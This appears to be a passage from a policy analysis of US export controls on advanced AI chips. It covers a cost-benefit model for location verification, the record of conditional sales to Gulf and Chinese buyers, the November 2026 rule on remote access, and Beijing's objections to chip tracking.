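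The result also depends on how much harm the government thinks a diverted chip does. If h were 4 instead of 8, the government would sell without checks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips. He thought it might soon stop caring. The rules of November 2026 suggest that it still cares, at least about the most advanced chips.

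The benefit of a sale may be smaller than the price of the chips suggests. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, refusing a Malaysian buyer mostly means that someone else gets the chips. The exporting country then loses only the extra benefit of selling to Malaysia rather than to another buyer, such as influence there or a customer who might otherwise build on Chinese hardware. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply.

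### From detecting to preventing

The least certain number in the model is q. In 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that someone would have to show location checks were workable before the agency tried to require them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). The evidence that they are workable is much better now, but there is still no good estimate of how much smuggling they would prevent.

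Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the methods in detail. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and delay-based checks qualified. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, delay-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is strong evidence for buying delay-based checks first, but detecting a diverted chip does not by itself prevent the harm it does. Avellar and Grunewald point out that someone still has to investigate the violation and act on it.

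Officials can turn detection into prevention by having an order delivered in stages. Suppose a buyer orders chips in four equal lots, and officials release each lot only after the previous one has passed its checks. If the checks detect that a smuggler has diverted the first lot, the smuggler loses the other three, which prevents three-quarters of the harm. If the checks detect 80% of smugglers, q is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, as in the example. But if officials are so slow that they stop only 40% of the harm from the smugglers they detect, q falls to 32%. The expected harm is then about 1.09, and the sale is no longer worthwhile. Giving BIS enough staff to act quickly could therefore matter as much as making the checks more accurate.

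The checks would also have to continue after installation. GeoComply and the American Security Fund cite a news report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used banned Nvidia chips that had first been installed in data centres in other countries. According to the report, the chips passed an inspection, and then someone dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. A daily location check should have raised an alarm soon after the chips were disconnected. A smuggler could still wait for the final delivery before moving any chips, so buyers would need to have something to lose after that, such as future orders.

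### Harm from the authorised buyer

The model so far assumes that chips do harm only if the buyer diverts them. That is roughly right for a Malaysian university but wrong for a Chinese AI developer, which might keep every chip where its licence requires and still use them to build a system that the seller fears.

To allow for this, let a be the harm expected from authorised use, and r the share of it that checks on users and uses prevent. The government should then sell when:

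b > p(1 − q)h + a(1 − r)

The table applies this to three imaginary buyers. As before, b = 1 and location checks prevent 60% of diversions. The other values are again illustrative. For the Chinese developer, p is zero because its chips can do harm without leaving the building.

| Buyer | Harm from diversion, without checks | Harm from authorised use | Total with location checks | Share of authorised-use harm that other checks must prevent |
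|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian university | 1.6 | 0 | 0.64 | None |
| Malaysian cloud company | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.14 | More than 28% |
| Chinese AI developer | 0 | 4 | 4 | More than 75% |

Location checks are enough to justify the sale to the university, but they make no difference to the sale to the Chinese developer, however accurate they are. To justify that second sale, the government would need checks on use that prevented more than three-quarters of the harm, and Avellar and Grunewald rated no near-term method of checking use above medium.

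Burga accepts this limit, even while arguing for easier sales elsewhere. Burga says security features would not make it safe to export AI chips to China or Russia, because a determined state could get around them. The table suggests a further reason: even if nobody could tamper with the chips, a location check would not address what the buyer does with them.

Selling a weaker chip can reduce the harm from authorised use, and Washington used this argument to justify reopening some sales to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its processing performance and memory bandwidth fall below set limits, which are high enough to include chips about as powerful as the H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that these sales still help Chinese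 companies ease a shortage of computing power and train frontier models. They also see no sign that the sales are slowing China's effort to replace American chips. If they are right, the harm is larger and the long-term benefit smaller than the policy assumes. Proof that every H200 was in its approved data centre would not change either judgement.

Cloud companies are the hardest of the three cases to judge, because a legal Malaysian data centre can serve Chinese customers. The US government and Nvidia have started to check those customers as well as the location of the chips. Faisal reports that under the November 2026 rule, a data centre abroad needs a licence if it supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance (roughly 760 H100s, by Burga's figures). Nvidia reportedly requires neoclouds to list their customers and how much computing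 each one needs before it allocates any chips. Such a list might reveal a customer like Alibaba, but it would not show what Alibaba was doing with the chips.

### Keeping the ban and adding the check

A government could accept all of this and still refuse to sell. Some supporters of the Chip Security Act see checks as an addition to existing restrictions. An article in the Washington Examiner argues for compulsory location verification but says the Act does not reduce the need for strong export controls. GeoComply and the American Security Fund predict that further Chinese advances on American chips would make Congress want tighter controls, which would increase the need for location checks. If they are right, companies that sell the checks would benefit from tighter restrictions.

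This is partly a sensible division of labour, because checks on chips in Malaysia help to enforce the ban on sales to China. Imposing both on the same buyer is harder, since a company that cannot legally buy any chips has none to check. The more realistic danger is that Malaysian buyers will accept the checks and still wait for licences that never come. In the example, each such refusal forgoes a net gain of 0.36. But an official whom Congress will blame for smuggled chips, and never for lost sales, may ignore the benefit of a sale and reject any check that does not prevent every diversion.

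At least one security feature has already led to looser export rules. Burga notes that in 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The government later made a similar exemption in its rules on military exports, and the major American cloud companies now advertise services that meet the standard. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because strong encryption makes stolen data useless to the thief, whereas a smuggled chip works just as well after it fails a location check. It would therefore be rash for officials to be as relaxed about chips as they can be about encrypted data.

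### False alarms and compliance costs

Checks also cost something, which reduces the benefit of a sale. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act partly because it considered the required features costly and unproven (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). If checks cost c, a sale is better than a ban when b − c > p(1 − q)h. In the example, this holds as long as c is below 0.36.

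The direct cost is probably far lower than that. The high estimate for landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. Spread over only the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported, that would be about $92 a year per chip, while Burga's figures imply a price of roughly $25,000 for an H100. Martin notes that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is free to customers.

False alarms could do more damage. Suppose 200 of 1,000 buyers divert their chips, as in the example's 20% risk. Brass and Aarne expect that perhaps half of honest buyers would fail the check under the strictest distance limit. At that rate, a check that caught all 200 smugglers would also flag 400 of the 800 honest buyers, so two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A government that stopped deliveries after every alarm would cut off half the honest buyers.

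Repeated measurements and closer landmarks might reduce the failure rate among honest buyers to 5%. There would then be 40 false alarms, or one in six of all alarms if the check still caught every smuggler, and BIS could send inspectors to investigate the alarms. Feldgoise recommends using physical inspections as a follow-up to delay-based checks. An honest cloud company in a city with poor internet connections could still fail repeatedly, and the condition might not be fair to it without a landmark nearby.

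### When better detection reveals more smuggling

Better detection could also make Congress less willing to allow sales. When prosecutors announced a smuggling case involving Thailand and Malaysia in November 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called it a reason to pass the Chip Security Act (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar: Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*, 2025). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls Is So Important* describes growing support in both parties for tighter controls. If checks exposed dozens of new cases, legislators might well respond with another ban.

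Even if the checks work, people might mistake a rise in reported cases for a rise in smuggling. Suppose smugglers divert 100 shipments a year and 25 are discovered, in line with the detection rate Juniewicz assumed. If checks then cut diversions to 60 but expose 80% of them, the public would hear about 48 cases instead of 25, although smuggling had fallen by 40%. A regulator could guard against this mistake by publishing the share of chips that passed their checks alongside the number of failures.

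If checks showed that the true risk of diversion in the example was 35%, not 20%, the expected harm would be 1.12 even with the checks in place, and the government should stop selling. But checks also show which buyers are responsible. If two companies out of ten divert everything and the rest divert nothing, the average risk is 20%, and a government that knows only the average may refuse all ten. If checks identify the two, it can keep selling to the other eight. Burga similarly proposes that BIS revise its list of risky destinations as location data show where most diversion happens.

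### Buyers who go elsewhere

The Semiconductor Industry Association also warned that rushed requirements could undermine global trust in American chips. According to Transformer, foreign governments might see tracked chips as surveillance tools and buy from Huawei instead.

This objection is weak for buyers who would otherwise face a ban, because a ban sends all of them to other suppliers, while a check sends away only those who refuse it. It is much stronger for buyers who could already get chips freely. For example, an unchecked sale to a Japanese company with a 5% risk of diversion has an expected harm of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 and a net gain of 0.6. If a tracking requirement drives that company to another supplier, the seller loses that 0.6, which is more than it gains when checks make a sale possible to one of the riskier buyers in the earlier example.

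How many buyers would leave depends on what else they can get. The CAIS Action Fund puts Huawei's output at only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 alone was about 1.8 million. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its AI chip production in 2026, so the output figure may be out of date, but even three times as many chips would not have met that demand. As long as Chinese customers take most of what Huawei makes, buyers elsewhere have little bargaining power. They will have more when Huawei has chips to spare, and an American demand for tracking could then drive away buyers who would accept it today.

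## What happened when the United States sold chips on conditions?

Buyers deciding whether to accept tracking can look at how buyers fared under earlier conditions. Since 2024 the United States has offered chips conditionally to trusted data centres, Gulf companies and Chinese internet firms. Most of these arrangements changed or collapsed within a year, and the published terms included almost no location checks.

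### Approved data centres

BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme in October 2024 so that trusted operators would not have to wait for a licence on every order. The programme was open to operators in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo (Federal Register, 2024).

To apply, an operator had to list its current and potential customers, disclose any dealings with organisations on US blacklists, and describe its guards, its computer security and how much computing each type of work would need. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application and considered whether the operator's own government had given the US government assurances about the technology, so even a careful company could be refused because of its government.

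Approved operators had to report twice a year on the chips they held, how the chips were being used and how much each customer used. They had to let American officials review their records on site and could move chips only between their own approved locations. These terms are among the most thorough that BIS has published because they cover users as well as location and continue after the sale.

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an operator's approval, and the notice did not provide for lighter reporting after years of compliance. The conditions on a chip would lapse only if BIS stopped requiring a licence for that chip in that country, and an operator could not bring that about by complying.

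BIS expected about ten applications. It publishes the names of approved companies, but the notice does not require it to publish their inventories or the results of its reviews, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the checks worked.

Since 2007, an older branch of the programme has let selected companies in China receive certain controlled goods, including chipmaking equipment, without individual licences. The South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix used it to equip their Chinese factories. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would revoke their status at the end of the year, calling the arrangement a loophole. It did not accuse either company of breaking the terms. Officials later granted both companies annual licences for 2026, so they kept their access but no longer had any assurance that it would continue.

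### Caps that never took effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the data-centre programme fifteen weeks after creating it, as part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered nearly the whole world. Eighteen close allies could keep buying freely, countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying, and the rest faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

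A buyer in one of these capped countries could get chips in several ways. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for small orders, up to 26.9 million points of total processing performance per buyer each year. It also explains that the rule split the data-centre programme in two. One part was for companies approved in a single country, and the other was for companies from the United States or its close allies that operated in many. In H100s, the limits were roughly as follows:

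| Route | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 1,700 a year for each buyer |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for the whole country from 2025 to 2027 |
| Company approved in one country | 320,000 for each company by the end of 2027 |
| Company approved worldwide | No more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one capped country |

According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), chips that a company bought under an ordinary licence counted against its country's allocation. Once BIS approved the company, it no longer needed licences and had its own allocation, which would have left more of the national allocation for other buyers in the country.

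This programme offered a larger reward for passing security checks than any other described here. One approved company could have bought more than six times as many chips as all the buyers in its country that relied on ordinary licences.

No company ever received that reward, so any company that had spent the spring improving its security to qualify gained nothing from the programme. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The rule formally remained in place for another 18 months, during which companies could not be sure which of its provisions still applied.

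### Chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates was one of the countries whose chip imports the Diffusion Rule would have capped. In May 2025, days after his administration abandoned the rule, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced an AI partnership. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. That annual limit would have been ten times what the rule allowed the country in three years of ordinary licences, though the Emirates' record had hardly changed since the rule was issued in January.

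Under the terms, the Emirates promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States, guard against the diversion of chips, and build or finance data centres in America at least as large as the ones at home. Saudi Arabia made a separate investment pledge, which it raised from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion in November 2025.

That month the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It said both companies would have to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them in detail, so outsiders know little about how American officials would check on the chips.

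G42 is the best evidence that a buyer can earn access through its conduct. American officials had long worried about its links to China. By early 2024 it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the Emirates. In September 2025 the Trump administration allowed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. G42 received its own authorisation two months later.

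G42 changed its behaviour, an American company ran the first chips, and G42 later got chips of its own, which is roughly the sequence that supporters of conditional access would hope to see. But the Emirates was promising huge investments in the United States over the same period, so it is impossible to tell how much of G42's access was due to its change in behaviour rather than to those promises.

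### The H20 and a share of the revenue

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, its weaker chips for the Chinese market, in the quarter that ended in late April 2025, just as the government began to require licences for them. The government relented in July, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give it 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

The payment was the main new condition. Officials announced no location check, audit programme or volume limit to go with it. Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation setting out the payment. The payment did not reduce the risk that a Chinese buyer would use the chips for military work.

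By then, Washington had changed the terms three times in about four months, and Chinese officials were questioning the H20's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in late October 2025, roughly 1% of the earlier figure. The government's 15% share would have been at most $7.5 million.

### What the H200 rule required

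In December 2025 Trump offered China a much more powerful chip on stricter terms. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published the terms in a rule that required an exporter to make nine certifications before officials would review a sale to China case by case. The rule covered chips that were already on sale in the United States and had a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

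| Subject | Requirement | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | China may receive no more than half the computing power that American customers have received from the same chip model | Exporter's sales figures |
| American supply | Sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them | Exporter's certification and supporting data |
| Testing | A laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States | Independent American laboratory |
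| Use | No military, intelligence or weapons use | Exporter's confirmation |
| Customers | The buyer must screen its customers and name remote users from China and certain other countries | Buyer, through the exporter |
| Payment | None in the rule | Not applicable |

The volume limit counts all sales since the chip's launch. For example, if American customers had received 800,000 H200s by the time of an application, Chinese customers could receive 400,000 in total. The limit rises with American sales, so a Chinese company cannot raise it by complying with the other terms.

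The government collected its 25% through a separate order. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that on 14 January Trump imposed the tariff on certain chips imported into the United States but not intended for use there. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new review policy covered only chips exported from the United States. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips to America, pay the tariff and have them tested before sending them on to China. Officials would still have presumed against the sale if Nvidia had shipped them directly from Taiwan. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxed the chips as imports.

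The rule's strictest check was the laboratory test before export, which confirms only that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter said. Officials were mainly worried about how buyers would use the chips afterwards, but once the chips were in China, the rule relied mostly on the buyer's documents. Although BIS promised to confirm the accuracy of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", the rule did not specifically require location checks, inspections in China or proof of what the chips were doing.

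One condition also covered the AI models that customers trained on the chips. If a buyer rented out its H200s, the exporter had to verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers would transfer the resulting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone not named on the licence, unless BIS agreed. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would prevent them from publishing the weights of a model trained on rented H200s, and the rule sets no end date for the restriction.

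The rule also treated Chinese companies less favourably outside China than inside it. Officials would review an H200 sale to an Alibaba data centre in China case by case, but would apply a presumption of denial to the same sale to an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia.

### What Washington licensed and Beijing let in

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The approvals made little difference for months. In July, Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) that more buyers were getting licenses but deliveries remained negligible.

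Sales then picked up. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, which include the H200, to China. AsiaOne also reports that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. These figures are consistent. If an H200 costs at least $25,000, roughly what Burga's figures imply for the older H100, $2.4 billion would buy at most 96,000 chips, or 9,600 for each of the ten approved companies.

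AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland. Chinese technology companies wanted them, but the government was reluctant to increase the country's reliance on American technology. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips exported there legally would already have met the American conditions.

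The size of the stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Under the 50% limit, American customers would also have had to receive at least 1.2 million H200s. Nvidia might not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, or the two unnamed people who gave the number might have been wrong. But even if the true figure were 200,000, Beijing would have been holding back about twice as many chips as that quarter's sales could account for.

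### Why Nvidia stopped

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

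Beijing's restrictions may help explain why Nvidia would stop selling altogether, since they made large sales unlikely. But Nvidia had just sold $2.4 billion worth of chips despite them, so they are not a full explanation unless Chinese officials had also ended the smaller approvals.

Nvidia's political position had also changed. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that on the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia also created a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. The committee's chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). These events suggest that Nvidia had come to see the sales as a political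 or legal risk, though the evidence is circumstantial. Kress did not accuse any Chinese buyer of breaking its terms when she announced the halt.

The arrangement had lasted ten months. The US government had not withdrawn its approval, and some Chinese companies still wanted the chips, but a licence does not oblige anyone to go through with a sale.

### New limits on renting

BIS had released its rule on remote access the day before Kress's announcement. Until then, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could generally rent them abroad.

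The rule controls the chips that a data centre receives, not the rental contract. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is a fair summary of its effect but not of how it works legally.

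The threshold, about 760 H100s, is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. It applies to the combined total for data centres that share work over a network. If three linked sites each provided Chinese companies with 5 million points, their total of 15 million would put all three over the threshold.

The rule also counts the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to Alibaba's Singapore office. Morrison Foerster explains that a data centre that bought its chips for local customers still needs a licence if it later provides Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount.

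The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will "face future export restrictions". The stated penalty is the loss of future chips, not the shutdown of existing ones. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, 29 days before the licence deadline, so operators may have to apply before they know whether BIS will revise the threshold.

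BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is a condition rather than an outright ban. The rule also creates an odd difference between renting and owning. A Malaysian cloud company can get case-by-case review for chips it plans to rent to Alibaba, but under the January rule, officials would presume against approving a sale of the same chips to Alibaba for its own data centre nearby.

The early cost appears large. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled within three weeks of the rule's release. Some of that business may resume if BIS grants licences quickly.

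The Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and drafted the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen with a BIS rule, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Stan also notes that Huang resigned days before the announcement, having admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive.

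The scandal probably affected the timing of the remote access rule more than the idea behind it. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described a plan that officials might share with industry as early as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Officials had a security reason for the rule, since rented chips can train the same models as purchased ones, and a political reason to issue it quickly.

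### Nvidia's terms for cloud companies

Nvidia began tightening its own terms before the government acted. On 9 November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners, which in effect capped Chinese customers at 49% of a partner's business.

A quota based on shares restricts small cloud providers more than the government's fixed threshold does, and large providers less. If the quota applied to computing power, a company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the number that triggers the licence requirement. A company with 1,000 H100s could rent out only 490, well below that number.

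Nvidia can introduce terms like the quota, the customer lists and the Fleet Intelligence requirement without a public comment period, and a rejected company has no obvious way to appeal. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else. But it has a commercial reason to keep reliable customers, and it could relax its terms for them much faster than a government could rewrite a regulation.

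These terms may already be making chips harder to get in China. Downing reports that black-market prices for racks of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. But enforcement against smugglers and growing demand could also have raised prices, so the increase does not show how well the quota works.

### Did good conduct earn better terms?

The arrangements varied widely in how long they lasted and why they changed:

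| Arrangement | How long the terms lasted | Known volume | Main reasons for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data-centre programme | 15 weeks before BIS rewrote it | About ten applications expected | The Diffusion Rule |
| Diffusion Rule | Never enforced | None | A new administration, amid protests from industry and allies |
| Gulf authorisations | Began in November 2025 for G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s approved for each | Company reforms, investment pledges and diplomacy |
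| H20 sales with a revenue share | Sales had almost stopped within months | About $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 | American policy reversals, then Chinese objections |
| H200 sales | Ten months | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 | Lobbying and a Trump–Xi summit before the sales began; Nvidia gave no reason for ending them |
| Rental to Chinese companies abroad | Generally legal until November 2026 | No official total | Security concerns and political pressure in Washington |

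G42 is the only buyer in the table that clearly made reforms before getting wider access. Most of the other terms applied to whole countries or chip models, so an individual buyer's record could make little difference. The Diffusion Rule would have rewarded companies for meeting security standards, but the government abandoned it before they could benefit.

Bad conduct had more influence. The smuggling cases in Southeast Asia helped bring about the licence requirement for five countries, so an honest Malaysian buyer could lose access because of what its neighbours did. According to Stan, even the exemption for American-headquartered companies depends on monthly reports.

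The United States loosened its terms for the Gulf in 2025 and for H200 sales to China in January 2026, then tightened them for Southeast Asia and for Chinese companies renting chips abroad that November. The biggest changes followed elections, summits, lobbying and scandals more closely than they followed inspection results. A buyer might reasonably conclude that investing in the United States or hiring a good lobbyist would improve its access more than keeping perfect records.

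That conclusion could be too pessimistic. No American chip programme has run long enough for a buyer to build up several years of clean reports, and H200s reached China in large numbers for only a few months. The licence applications due by 17 February 2027 will be a better test. Some data centres that apply will have detailed records of their chips and customers and others will have very few, and BIS will have to review them all under the same rule. If those with detailed records get approval faster or with fewer restrictions, other buyers will have a reason to accept checks.

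## How do China and other buyers see tracked chips?

Most checks on exported chips depend on the buyer's cooperation, since the buyer has to open its network to the landmark servers, keep records or let inspectors in. China's government objected to tracked chips in July 2025, months before Nvidia announced any location software. Malaysia's government, by contrast, has asked the US government for more information about who is importing the chips.

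### The summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. According to the CAC's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

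The CAC cited no test of an H20. In effect, it confronted Nvidia with claims made by American supporters of tracking. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, for which developers have built a rudimentary location check. An H20 could probably respond to a landmark server if someone installed the right firmware, but that isn't evidence that anyone had.

The fear of a remote shutdown is harder to dismiss. CNAS estimated that leading companies might need up to four years to make on-chip controls secure against a skilled owner trying to defeat them. But a government that wanted to switch off a rival's chips once, in a crisis, might not need controls that strong if it acted by surprise. Nvidia cannot easily prove that its chips have no such switch.

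A summons carries no penalty, and the largest fine that Geopolitechs lists for companies under the relevant laws is 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons.

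The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had already warned on 21 July that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use them to control devices or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips, so the idea now had support from the White House as well as members of Congress.

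Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

### Is a location check a backdoor?

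On the evening of the summons, Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper, Southern Metropolis Daily, that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. The following week it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia was reassuring Beijing that its chips had no such features and urging Washington not to require them.

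Nvidia mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, which hackers could find and use. As a precedent, it cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip was meant to protect messages while letting the government recover the keys, but researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

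These comparisons are a strong argument against a disabling mechanism, since anyone who stole the means to stop thousands of chips could do enormous damage. They are a weaker argument against a delay-based location check. A landmark server detects that a particular chip is running and estimates how far away it is. A thief who broke into the server could not use that information to read the owner's data or stop the chip. A stolen registry might still reveal where a country keeps its AI chips, which a hostile government would like to know.

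The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that compulsory location verification could weaken the systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies. The risk is real, because attackers can try to exploit any program that answers messages from outside. Its size depends on how engineers build the check, and the latest public draft of the Act would also allow audits that add no code to the chip.

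Supporters of the Act reply that they don't want backdoors either. A public check that can only report is not a backdoor in the ordinary sense, because it is not concealed and gives nobody access to the system. Nvidia makes a similar distinction in its statement, defending monitoring software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent". But since 30 November it has required GPU-rental companies outside the United States to run its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Those customers know about the software, but they can refuse it only by going without new Nvidia chips.

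Some of this dispute is about engineering, and better evidence could settle it. The rest is about what the US government might do later:

| Question | Kind of dispute | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chip report its location or obey a remote stop command today? | Technical | Independent tests of the hardware and firmware |
| Who can sign new firmware? | Technical | Nvidia's design documents and an audit of its signing keys |
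| Can the owner refuse an update and keep using the chip? | Technical and contractual | Tests, and the terms of sale |
| Who will see the location records? | Partly trust | Limits in law or contract, with outside audits |
| Will Washington order Nvidia to add a restriction later? | Trust | Binding legal limits and years of consistent conduct |

If Nvidia published Fleet Intelligence's customer-side code as promised, that would help answer the first question, although outsiders would also have to examine the firmware on the chip. It would not help answer the last question, because Nvidia is an American company and a Chinese buyer cannot know what American officials will decide later. The Chip Security Act's clause about kill switches would not answer it either, because the clause does not ban them.

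A cautious owner can protect its chips from remote commands by disconnecting them from outside networks, although this would not help with a chip that needs an expiring licence. But a disconnected chip cannot respond to a landmark server, so a location condition requires a Chinese buyer to keep open a connection that it might want to close.

### Beijing's complaints in 2026

Chinese officials still condemn American chip policy, but their reported complaints in 2026 have been mainly about access and legal reach. After senators moved in July to add the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the defence bill, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, accused the United States of politicising trade and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Liu did not mention tracking or backdoors in the remarks that Chow quotes.

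The foreign ministry took a similar line on 17 November, the day after BIS released its rule on remote access and Southeast Asia. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for American attempts to apply American law to people and companies abroad. The commerce ministry urged Washington to return to consultation and threatened unspecified countermeasures if it did not, according to *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state agency. Stuttaford's National Review column *Nvidia* (2026) suggests that China may again use rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, as leverage.

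At the same press conference, a reporter asked Guo about the American investigation into whether a Singaporean company had illegally sent Nvidia chips to China. Guo replied only that China's position on American chips was consistent, according to *外交部回应美国政府调查涉英伟达芯片一事* by 王 and 朱 (2026), two reporters for the state broadcaster.

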